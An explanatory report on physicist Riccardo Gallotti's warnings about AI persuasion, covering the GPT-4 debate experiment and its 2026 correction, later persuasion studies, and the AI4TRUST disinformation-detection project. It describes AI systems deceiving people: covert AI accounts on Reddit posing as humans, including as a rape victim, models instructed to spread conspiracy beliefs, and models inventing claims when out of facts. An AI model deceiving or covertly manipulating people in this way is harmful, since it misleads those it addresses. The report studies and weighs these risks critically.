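# Riccardo Gallotti on AI-driven manipulation, microtargeting and misinformation

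## Who is Riccardo Gallotti, and what did the GPT-4 debate experiment find?

Riccardo Gallotti is an Italian physicist who studies how people behave individually and in groups. Since 2025 he has also spoken publicly about AI as a tool of persuasion. He heads the Complex Human Behaviour Lab at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento. His CV, *Riccardo Gallotti*, lists a physics doctorate at Bologna on the statistics of car journeys, research posts in France and Spain, and work at FBK since October 2018, as head of the lab from January 2022. He began studying false information in 2020, through a project that tracked misleading claims about Covid-19. He later coordinated AI4TRUST, a project to build AI tools for fact-checkers and journalists. It ran from January 2023 to February 2026 with about €5.95 million from the EU, according to FBK's *AI4TRUST*.

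Gallotti's comments on persuasion draw on one experiment, which he carried out with Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 19 May 2025. FBK lists the article in its repository under Salvi and Gallotti (2025), crediting Gallotti with "supervision" and Salvi with "investigation". Salvi, the first author, did a master's degree with West at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and was a visiting fellow at FBK, according to his personal web page, *Francesco Salvi*.

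A large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language. Personalisation means adapting an argument to what is known about the person addressed. Microtargeting is personalisation in a campaign, so that different people or groups receive different messages. Misinformation is false or misleading content whatever the intent, while disinformation is spread to deceive. Gallotti dislikes the phrase "fake news" and uses "misinformation" more narrowly. In the FBK interview *Artificial intelligence will help in fighting fake news* (2023), he reserved it for honest mistakes.

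### How the debates worked

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared an LLM with people in live conversation, whereas most earlier work had compared single written messages. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they recruited 900 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, software randomly assigned everyone who had finished an opponent, a topic and a side to defend. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates the opponent could also see the participant's answers. When that opponent was GPT-4, the researchers told it to "astutely use this information to craft arguments".

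The topics were 30 propositions about American political and social life. The researchers started with 60, asked US residents to rate them, and dropped those on which nearly everyone agreed and those that seemed hard to debate. They sorted the rest into three sets of ten by how far the raters' opinions were from neutral. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier working paper on the first 820 participants, includes an example from each set: whether the penny should stay in circulation (weak opinions), whether scientists should use animals in research (medium), and whether colleges should consider race in admissions (strong).

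The experiment had 12 conditions, combining two kinds of opponent (GPT-4 or a human), with or without personal data, and three sets of topics. Each condition had 50 debates, for a total of 600. The 300 debates against GPT-4 required one participant each and the 300 between humans required two, so 900 people took part.

In each debate, participants first had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, before they knew which side they would argue. They then had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again, guessed whether they had faced a human or an AI, and learned the answer.

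The researchers wanted to measure movement towards the opponent, so they reversed the scale for anyone who had argued in favour, turning a rating *A* into 6 − *A*. A participant who defended a proposition and whose rating fell from 4 to 3 would score 2 before the debate and 3 after, a one-point move towards the opponent.

### The results against human opponents

The headline numbers are changes in odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For each cut on the five-point scale (above 1, above 2, and so on), the researchers' statistical model compares the odds that a participant ends above the cut with the same odds in ordinary human debates, holding the participant's first rating fixed. The model has each type of opponent multiply the odds by one factor, the same at every cut:

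odds(final score > *a*) = factor × odds(final score > *a* in human–human debates), for *a* = 1, 2, 3, 4

A factor of 1.812 is a rise of 81.2%. The 95% confidence interval (CI) is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and *P* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of opponent had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when *P* is below 0.05.

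| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement, against human–human debates | 95% CI | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the human baseline. The experiment was too small to tell whether GPT-4 without the data was somewhat better than people or slightly worse. People who had the data gained no measurable advantage, though they had to read and use it within a time limit.

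An 81.2% rise in odds means a smaller rise in probability. For example, if a participant has a 25% chance of ending above a given point on the rating scale after debating a human, the odds are 1 to 3, or about 0.33. Multiplying those odds by 1.812 gives 0.60, or a chance of about 38% after debating personalised GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues also estimated the advantage of personalised GPT-4 over humans at 0.36 points on the rating scale (95% CI 0.12 to 0.60), using a simpler regression that they consider less suited to such ratings.

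Part of that gap exists because participants who debated another human moved away from their opponent's position. In the working paper, they moved 0.22 points away on average, while those who debated personalised GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards its position. The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves of the side they had to defend, since they wrote their own arguments before reading their opponent's. Personalised GPT-4 shifted opinion only slightly in its direction, and its effect looks strong partly because it is compared with human opponents, who tended to push participants the other way.

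For topics on which opinion was strong, the effect of personalised GPT-4 was +64.2%, with a CI from −14.7% to +216.1% (*P* = 0.14). This does not establish that firm convictions resist AI persuasion, because each set of topics holds only a third of the debates, the estimate is still large, and the researchers describe a significant effect "across all topic clusters" in their original preregistered analysis. Opinion strength was also assigned to topics rather than individual participants, and in the working paper it corresponded very poorly to how strongly participants felt before debating.

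Sides were assigned at random, so many people had to argue for things they did not believe and may have argued weakly. The researchers checked this by keeping only the opponents whose assigned side matched their prior opinion. The effect of personalised GPT-4 was then +122.8%, which is evidence against weak arguing as the explanation, but the confidence interval (+6.2% to +367.3%) is too wide to pin down the size of the effect.

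Other limits come from the study's design. The debates were between anonymous strangers and followed fixed stages, unlike most arguments on social media. Participants were paid and knew they were in an experiment. The researchers did not deliberately recruit experts such as campaigners or competitive debaters, so the human opponents were ordinary Prolific workers with a few minutes to type. Participants gave their second rating right after the debate and were not asked again later. Salvi and colleagues call the work "a proof of concept" and leave open how persuasive LLMs are outside the laboratory.

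### Where 64.4% comes from

The press mostly reported this result as 64.4%, another figure from the article, instead of giving the odds.

Take two participants who started from the same view, one of whom debated personalised GPT-4 and the other a human. Choose a cut on the scale. Let *p* be the chance that the first ends above it and *q* the chance that the second does. GPT-4 does better than the human opponent with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and the human does better with probability *q*(1 − *p*). Divide one by the other and the result is the ratio of the two odds, 1.812. In the remaining pairs both participants land on the same side of the cut, and these are ties. Leave the ties out, and GPT-4's share of what is left is

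1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644, or 64.4%.

This is exact for any single cut of the five-point scale and approximate for the scale as a whole. Gallotti stated the figure correctly in FBK's announcement of 20 May 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) now more persuasive than humans in debates?*, where he said that GPT-4 was more convincing in 64.4% of the cases "where there was a clear difference in persuasive effectiveness".

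Others reported the result less carefully. MIT Technology Review wrote that GPT-4 was "64% more persuasive" than humans, an error that goes back at least to the publisher, Springer Nature. In its press release, carried by the science news site Scimex as *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, Springer Nature wrote that GPT-4 was more persuasive "64% of the time" in the first sentence, but "64.4% more persuasive" further down. The first wording describes how often GPT-4 was more persuasive, and the second describes by how much. If GPT-4 and humans were equally persuasive, each would prevail in 50% of the untied pairs, and the second wording would wrongly describe GPT-4 as "50% more persuasive".

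A later FBK article, *Conversations with Machines* (2025), about Gallotti's appearance at the Wired Next Fest in Rovereto that October, describes the AI as "more persuasive to the audience" in 64.4% of cases. The experiment had no audience and measured only whether the opposing participant was persuaded. The article also omits that the 64.4% figure excludes ties. If four in ten pairs were tied, for example, GPT-4 would have come out ahead in about 39% of all pairs. The wording is FBK's summary, not a quotation from Gallotti.

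### The correction of September 2026

The table above compares everything with human debates. Testing whether the personal data helped GPT-4 requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it, and the published article contained a mistake in this comparison. The authors had reported *P* = 0.04 and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it. The 2024 working paper had given the same *P* value.

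On 3 September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction*. When they reran the analysis with the correct reference group, the difference in the odds was +48.7%, with a CI from −2.9% to +127.6% and *P* = 0.0678, which they round to 0.07. The original results already implied a difference of about this size, since dividing their two factors for GPT-4, 1.812 by 1.219, gives about 1.49, but the authors had overstated how certain it was.

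The finding that GPT-4 with personal data beat ordinary human opponents still stands, with its numbers unchanged, but the experiment no longer shows that the data added to GPT-4's advantage. The authors now advise caution in crediting the result to personalisation, since GPT-4's general persuasive ability might account for it. They attribute the unclear outcome to the small number of debates per condition. That seems fair, because p-values of 0.04 and 0.07 differ little as evidence, and the interval allows for anything from no benefit to a doubling of the odds. A benefit from personal data remains plausible.

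The original article already gave some reason for doubt. GPT-4 wrote in a more analytical and less readable style than the human debaters, but its style was much the same with or without personal data. The researchers guessed that the data had changed which issues GPT-4 raised, and called the mechanism an open question. Later experiments by Hackenburg and Tappin, with 19 LLMs and 76,977 participants, added to the doubt by finding that personalisation had smaller effects than the way developers train and prompt a model.

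In the corrected text, the authors still describe GPT-4 as "leveraging personal information more effectively than humans". The estimates point that way, since personal information was associated with higher odds for GPT-4 (+48.7%) and lower odds for people (−15.7%). But neither change is statistically significant, and the correction notice contains no test of the difference between them.

### What participants thought they were debating

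Participants who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about three times in four. Those who debated a human guessed correctly 52% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was therefore persuasive even though its style made it recognisable.

Participants who *believed* they had debated an AI also moved further towards their opponent than those who believed they had debated a person (odds +37.4%, 95% CI +3.0% to +83.3%, *P* = 0.03). Gallotti and his co-authors offer two explanations. People may find it easier to concede a point when no human is there to see them lose. Or they may have changed their minds first, because the arguments were good, and then concluded from the quality of the writing that a machine had produced it. The researchers say they cannot tell which is right, and FBK's announcement in May 2025 repeated this caution. FBK's October article left it out and said that participants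 "knew" they were dealing with a machine and were more likely to change their opinions as a result, although nobody knew until the debate was over and they had given their final rating.

The researchers also reran the main analysis, adjusting for participants' guesses about their opponent. The advantage of personalised GPT-4 over human opponents shrank only slightly, from +81.2% to +70.2%, and they conclude that these beliefs cannot explain it. Participants guessed after the debate, however, so the adjustment does not settle whether their beliefs about the opponent came before or after their change of opinion.

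## What does Gallotti warn of, and how far does the evidence support it?

Gallotti warns that someone could use LLMs to run many online accounts at once and shift public opinion before anyone could correct what the accounts wrote. He has given this warning mostly in short remarks to journalists and at public events.

### His statements since April 2025

On 3 April 2025, about six weeks before the debate experiment appeared, Gallotti discussed disinformation on the Italian news channel Sky TG24. He complained that X no longer gave researchers free access to data and that Meta had shut down tools they relied on, in remarks quoted in FBK's *AI4Trust, intelligenza artificiale contro la disinformazione* (2025). His team had also asked platforms for data under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but had not yet succeeded.

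Gallotti's warning about persuasion came with the experiment. In May 2025 he told MIT Technology Review that it was already technically possible to build a network of LLM-run accounts that could nudge public opinion in a chosen direction. He added that such diffuse influence would be very hard to debunk in real time. That summer he gave a talk in Trento called "Persuasive AI". According to the abstract in FBK's *Speck&Tech 77 "Change my mind"*, LLMs are "no longer just generating text" but "shaping opinions", and out-persuade people "especially when using even minimal personal data". The first claim goes further than a paid experiment can support, and the correction of September 2026 weakened the second.

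Gallotti gave a broader warning at Wired Next Fest in October 2025. He said that AI had made persuasion "easier, faster and more accessible" (FBK's translation), and that anyone could now produce realistic text, images and video without special skills. He saw risks in this "from hate campaigns to political manipulation". He also warned that microtargeting and disinformation campaigns run by bots could steer public opinion in ways that are hard to control. A misplaced quotation mark in the English version leaves the speaker unclear, but the Italian press release, Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Dialogando con le macchine* (2025), quotes the whole passage as Gallotti's.

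Gallotti's later remarks are mostly about detecting disinformation. In the European Commission's 2026 article *An arms race over disinformation*, he says researchers are caught in "a continuous loop" of trying to catch up with the latest technology.

In these statements, Gallotti speaks of "public opinion" and "political manipulation", but he does not say that AI will change votes or decide an election. Other people raised elections at events where he spoke. In Brussels in December 2025, Krisztina Stump, a European Commission official, called disinformation a real threat "especially in electoral contexts", according to FBK's *FBK in Brussels to support the European Democracy Shield* (2025). Gallotti also introduced a debate held by the news outlet Euractiv in February 2026, where most of the panel thought it unrealistic to restrict AI tools in election campaigns. A summary by the Basque government's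 office in Brussels, Delegación de Euskadi para la Unión Europea's *AI and disinformation* (2026), does not attribute that view to Gallotti in particular.

### The five premises

Gallotti told MIT Technology Review what was technically possible, and did not claim that anyone had done it. For such a network to work as he fears, most or all of the following would have to be true:

1. LLMs persuade in conversation at least as well as people do.
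2. Personal data makes them more persuasive, at little cost.
3. One operator can run many accounts together without anyone noticing.
4. The accounts reach people who will engage with them.
5. Correction comes too late.

The second premise matters mainly for microtargeting, since a bot network could send everyone the same arguments.

The debate experiment tested the first premise, using ordinary people as the human opponents. It also tested the second, but that result has been inconclusive since the correction. It has no bearing on the other three, because each participant met a single opponent in a debate the researchers arranged and paid for, and nobody tried to correct the arguments afterwards.

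### Do LLMs persuade as well as people?

Much stronger evidence for the first premise came in June 2026 from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

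The researchers chose human persuaders who were far better prepared than those in the debate experiment. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Later, 43 of them returned to spend eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

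| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All five leads are statistically significant. Unlike GPT-4's lead in the debate experiment, they are not even partly due to people moving away from human opponents. Participants here had no side to defend, and every group of humans moved them in the intended direction, but the AI models moved them further.

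In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave on average about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations.

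The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to +1.6). The restriction also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

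Earlier results were more mixed. Linch cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues that pooled seven studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. Those studies used older models, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that LLMs and humans are equally persuasive. Still, the meta-analysis makes the debate experiment look less typical of its time than it did from the headlines.

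In a study more directly relevant to politics, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had more than 5,800 people talk to an AI about candidates for president or prime minister in the United States, Canada and Poland. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the AI changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. But according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, the effects on attitudes to candidates were weaker and less consistent than the effects of conversations about a single political issue, which moved attitudes by roughly 10 points out of 100. Anyone who extends Gallotti's warning from public opinion to election results should expect smaller effects than those in the table.

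So the first premise holds for text conversations, and holds more firmly now than when Gallotti first relied on it.

### Does personal data add much?

The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Hackenburg and Tappin's study of 19 models found little gain in persuasiveness from personalisation and, as Simon recounts, a larger one from filling replies with facts. David Rand, who worked on the *Nature* study, saw the same pattern there. "The more factual claims the model made, the more persuasive it was," he told Scientific American. He added that a model starts making claims up when it runs out of accurate ones.

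There is some evidence on the other side. *L'intelligenza artificiale ha imparato come convincerci* (2026), a post on the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo's website, Il Blog di Beppe Grillo, gives a second-hand account of a study in *Scientific Reports*. It says the study found a chatbot more convincing when it adapted its language to the values of the person it was talking to. This finding may be compatible with the others, because a person's values differ from the demographic data used in the debate experiment. In the 2026 experiments, human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

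Gallotti's premise also needs qualifying on cost. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that LLM persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, so although generating the argument may cost almost nothing, the total falls by only about a quarter to a half. The evidence therefore supports Gallotti's "easier, faster and more accessible" for producing persuasive text, but less clearly for persuading a population.

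Microtargeting is currently the weakest part of Gallotti's warning. That doesn't reduce the danger from bot networks as much, because an operator who can persuade people by presenting many facts doesn't need to collect data on them first.

### Can many accounts work together unnoticed?

The best field evidence on covert accounts comes from an experiment that many people consider unethical. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The neuroscientist David Eagleman, in *When the bots came to debate*, reports a success rate of 17% for the generic accounts and 9% for those trained on comments that had previously changed people's minds. The human average was around 3%. According to Linch, one AI account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

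A few academics with modest resources thus passed AI accounts off as people in a public forum and changed minds there. This is close to what Gallotti described to MIT Technology Review, but on a small scale. A network large enough to affect national opinion might still be noticed, since thousands of accounts pushing in one direction leave patterns that a few do not.

An operator who wants to stay hidden would also have to give up some persuasiveness. The AI models in the 2026 experiments beat champion debaters by writing nearly 300 words in under a second, and a social media account that did this would reveal that it was automated. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. An account under those limits would still be about as persuasive as some of the best human debaters in the world, and roughly twice as persuasive as an ordinary person.

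Recognising an AI may protect readers less than one would expect. In the debate experiment, GPT-4 was persuasive even though most of its opponents recognised it as an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. It matters more if a platform discovers the accounts, because it can remove them.

Real influence campaigns use LLMs, but the documented ones can look quite traditional. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had disrupted a covert operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to promote a fake think tank and targeted Italy among other countries. Its output included copied academic work and a "sovereignty index" that flattered Moscow and portrayed Western countries as increasingly dependent, according to Decode39's *Russia's AI influence playbook reaches Italy* (2026). The operation used an LLM to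 help produce propaganda for a front organisation, not to run a crowd of bots arguing with voters one by one. OpenAI could see it because the operators used ChatGPT. A group running a freely downloadable model on its own computers would not be visible in that way, so the campaigns that companies expose are a poor guide to how many exist.

### Will people engage with them?

The strongest objections to the warning concern the fourth premise. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is the hard part. The experiments don't test the hard part, because researchers pay people to take part in the conversations. In the 2026 experiments, the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, says it is unclear to what extent people would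 have such conversations voluntarily.

A network's effect on public opinion depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. If a network draws one voter in a hundred into a conversation and moves each of them by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average opinion of all voters moves by a tenth of a point. A network that was half as persuasive but reached ten times as many people would move the average five times as far. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

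Linch goes further and treats the lack of visible effects as evidence about how persuasive the models are. If AI persuaded as well as professionals across the board, Linch argues, its influence should be easier to see. Linch therefore places current systems somewhere between the median human and the median professional, despite the experiments. This judgement does not contradict the results in the table, because it covers a much wider set of skills than debate, including attracting attention and building relationships.

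The Reddit experiment partly answers these objections, since nobody paid those users to reply. But they were on a forum that exists for people to have their minds changed, unlike most people on social media. Hackenburg and colleagues point to a different route. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being tricked into it, sometimes about politics, and those conversations can shift their views. The influence would come from the companies that build the chatbots, or from whoever can steer them, so searching for fake accounts would not detect it.

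The lack of observed effects does not show that bot networks are harmless, because diffuse influence is hard to observe, especially for outsiders without access to the platforms' data. Gallotti complained about this lack of access in April 2025, and at the Euractiv event he again mentioned reduced access to data as one of the difficulties AI4TRUST had faced. But the difficulty of measuring the effect gives no reason to think the networks are succeeding either. For now, the fourth premise is plausible for people who seek out arguments and unproven for everyone else.

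### Does correction come too late?

Several findings suggest that fact-checkers would struggle to keep up with a bot network, though none of these experiments tested this. An AI model that makes 37 checkable claims in a 15-minute conversation would make 37,000 in a thousand such conversations. Many would be repeats, but fact-checkers wouldn't see any of them if the conversations were private. The people in the conversations would be little help, because in the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

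Some influence also contains nothing false to debunk. According to the Delegación de Euskadi para la Unión Europea, the Euractiv panel discussed campaigns that build up a mood or a storyline over time without relying on false information. Fact-checking cannot correct a one-sided selection of true facts, which may best explain Gallotti's remark that diffuse influence would be hard to debunk.

However, most of the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% CI 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change opinion much in the long run.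 An operator would have to keep returning to the same people, which makes attention an even greater obstacle. But if the conversation took place a few days before a vote, its effect would have little time to fade and fact-checkers would have little time to respond.

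## What does Gallotti want platforms, fact-checkers and governments to do?

Gallotti wants platforms to guard against AI persuasion and fact-checkers to use AI to find suspect posts. He also wants LLMs to write replies to misleading posts. He has given the most detail on finding suspect posts, which was the task of AI4TRUST, and the least on what the law should require.

### Safeguards on platforms

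Gallotti made his clearest request to platforms in FBK's announcement of 20 May 2025. Speaking for the research group, he said online platforms and social media should take the threat seriously and "strengthen their efforts to implement safeguards against AI-driven persuasion". He did not say which safeguards. A platform could limit automated accounts, label AI-written posts or show suspect posts to fewer people, and these measures would work very differently.

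Labels do not seem to make AI-written messages less persuasive, and they can also backfire. At an event in Brussels in December 2025, Kevin El Haddad of the University of Mons warned of "implied truth", where readers assume that posts without a warning are true because other posts carry one, according to *Meet the Future of AI* (2025), a summary by the European Digital Media Observatory. Removing posts is also difficult. The panel at the Euractiv conference agreed that most disinformation is legal, according to Delegación de Euskadi para la Unión Europea. A platform that finds it therefore still has to decide what to do.

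The debate article, which Gallotti co-wrote, also calls on researchers and platforms to develop countermeasures, as quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025). His main contribution to developing them has been AI4TRUST.

### How AI4TRUST works

AI4TRUST brought together 17 organisations in 11 countries, including the fact-checkers Maldita.es in Spain and Demagog in Poland. They built software that sorts through far more material than people could read and passes the riskiest items to human reviewers.

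The software starts by collecting posts from YouTube, Telegram and Bluesky, along with online news, according to the project's final summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. By the end of the project, it had stored over a billion entries, including 700 million Bluesky messages and 131 million Telegram messages from about 4,500 channels. When Gallotti described the project on Sky TG24 in April 2025, it was testing daily collection in eight languages on climate change, public health and the conditions of migrants, according to FBK's *AI4Trust, artificial intelligence against misinformation* (2025).

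AI models then examine the text, sound and pictures. The text model looks for 39 signals of six manipulation tactics, and other tools search for faked voices, altered video, sensational images and claims that fact-checkers have already examined in another language. Some of these tools work much better than others. The best audio detector had an error rate of 0.78% on a standard test of faked speech, while the text model had an F1 score of about 56%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases that the model finds. If those two shares were equal, about 44 of every 100 flags would be wrong, and the model would miss about 44 of every 100 real cases.

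A warning system combines the results of six tools into a risk category and shows which features led to it. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), the partner that developed the system, says the partners trained it on material that fact-checkers had annotated.

Professional fact-checkers review the flagged posts and make the final judgment on whether they are false or misleading. Their verdicts become new training data for the system. But the AI largely determines which posts the fact-checkers see, so a post it rates as harmless may never reach them.

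The platform has a toolbox for checking a single item, such as a suspicious video, and a dashboard for following topics and reviewing flagged posts. A third part, the "infodemic observatory", tracks waves of disinformation. The 206 people who tested the platform included journalists, fact-checkers and students. CORDIS describes the result as a minimum viable product, meaning a first usable version.

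Such a system needs constant upkeep, which Gallotti described in the European Commission's March 2026 article as a "continuous loop" of catching up with technology. In the same article, Akis Papadopoulos, who worked on a related project called AI4Media, says his team had to keep updating its models to detect newly generated images. AI4TRUST's funding ended in February 2026, and its detectors will become less reliable if nobody retrains them.

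### A false claim and a misleading truth

AI4TRUST's tools are well suited to a case the European Commission describes from the winter of 2025, when posts claimed that radical Islamists were "invading" Christmas markets. A photo of a heavily guarded market was AI-generated, and the videos were real but showed peaceful demonstrations. A detector could flag the photo as synthetic, and a reverse video search could find earlier copies of the videos with their original descriptions. A fact-checker could then confirm that the posts were false.

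Suppose a town records 1,000 crimes a year, and migrants, who make up 5% of its residents, commit 50 of them. A bot network accurately reports each of those 50 crimes and never mentions the other 950. Migrants' share of the crime equals their share of the population, but someone who follows the accounts will probably come to believe that they commit much more. The photos are genuine, the descriptions fit them, and no fact-check contradicts any of the posts. Examining one post at a time cannot reveal the deception, because it lies in what the accounts leave out.

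AI4TRUST might still catch the network in other ways. The text model could detect loaded language, although an LLM can easily write in a neutral tone. The partners also studied coordinated accounts on Telegram, YouTube and Bluesky, and 20 accounts that post the same reports within minutes of each other would look suspicious. But looking for coordination would not detect the misleading selection of reports, so it would miss one popular account that made the same selection.

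Two further gaps matter for the kind of persuasion Gallotti warns about. The final summary lists detectors for faked audio and video but none for LLM-written text, and the system has no access to private conversations with chatbots.

### Counter-narratives, and whose "early results" they are

In May 2025 Gallotti also proposed using LLMs against disinformation campaigns. They would write personalised counter-narratives to educate "bystanders who may be vulnerable to misleading content". He said that FBK was pursuing this through AI4TRUST and that "early results are encouraging, showing a reduction in conspiratorial beliefs" after dialogues with AI.

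The results almost certainly came from other researchers, although this sounds as if AI4TRUST had produced them. The Italian version, Provincia autonoma di Trento's *L'Intelligenza Artificiale (IA) è diventata più convincente degli esseri umani nei dibattiti?* (2025), mentions promising "first efforts in this direction" without saying whose they are. AI4TRUST's final summary mentions no trial of such dialogues, and none appears among the publications in CORDIS's *AI-based-technologies for trustworthy solutions against disinformation*. The project did build a tool that drafts short explanations of fact-checkers' verdicts. The project's partners report how closely the drafts match reference texts, but not whether they change anyone's mind.

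Gallotti's description fits an experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), published in *Science* eight months before his statement. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence. Belief fell by 20% on average among the 2,190 participants, and the effect lasted at least two months, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and the rest as misleading.

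In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern* explains that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They report that the corrected results have the same direction, significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating those results when it published the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the finding in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

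The original team, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, has also repeated it in two new experiments with 2,193 American adults, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026). They changed one feature of the dialogue at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and immediately after the dialogue.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
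| Standard dialogue, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Dialogue about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

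Only the version without evidence clearly did worse than the standard dialogue. The first experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about six points, so some of the other changes may have small effects. Still, one important result favours Gallotti's idea. A single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect, so a counter-narrative might work as a reply under a post, without a long conversation.

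However, the participants already believed a theory, had explained why, and had agreed to take part in a study. The bystanders Gallotti has in mind, who scroll past a misleading post, have done none of this and may ignore the reply. In the second experiment, only 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the standard dialogue.

### Who would write them, and with whose data?

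Counter-narratives rely on the same persuasive power that Gallotti warns about. The 2026 study *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* found that models told to mislead could increase participants' belief in a conspiracy theory. When participants saw a correction straight afterwards, they typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Debunking also had a larger effect than the misleading dialogues on what people were willing to share. The researchers therefore think that debunking bots might have an advantage over misleading ones. But they could show the correction to the people they had misled, while a fact-checker usually doesn't know who has talked to a bot.

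Gallotti has not said who would send the counter-narratives, what data the senders would use or whether recipients would have to consent. Depending on the answers, the result could be a fact-checking service or a propaganda campaign. If a government or platform inferred people's fears from their browsing and sent each of them a tailored political message, it would be doing the microtargeting he warns of, even if every message were true.

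The conspiracy experiments suggest a less intrusive approach. The AI adapted its arguments to what participants chose to write about their belief, so it did not need a hidden profile. Telling them in advance that it would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. A service could therefore ask for consent and say openly what it is doing, and it would probably keep most of its effect. It would reach fewer people, because those who most distrust fact-checkers would be the least likely to sign up.

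FBK is moving towards more personalisation. Its ECLIPSE project, which began in autumn 2025, will adapt counter-narratives to individual users and take their emotions into account, according to FBK's *HATEDEMICS wraps up, opening new paths against hate and disinformation* (2026). Marco Guerini, not Gallotti, leads the project. Its intended audience includes law enforcement, which makes the questions about data and consent more pressing.

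### Critical readers

At Wired Next Fest in October 2025, Gallotti also asked the public to think critically. "If the machine cannot be critical, we have to be," he said, according to FBK. The argument was that LLMs produce statistical language that reflects their training data. Alfio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Milan who spoke with him, wanted citizens to learn how machines generate that language.

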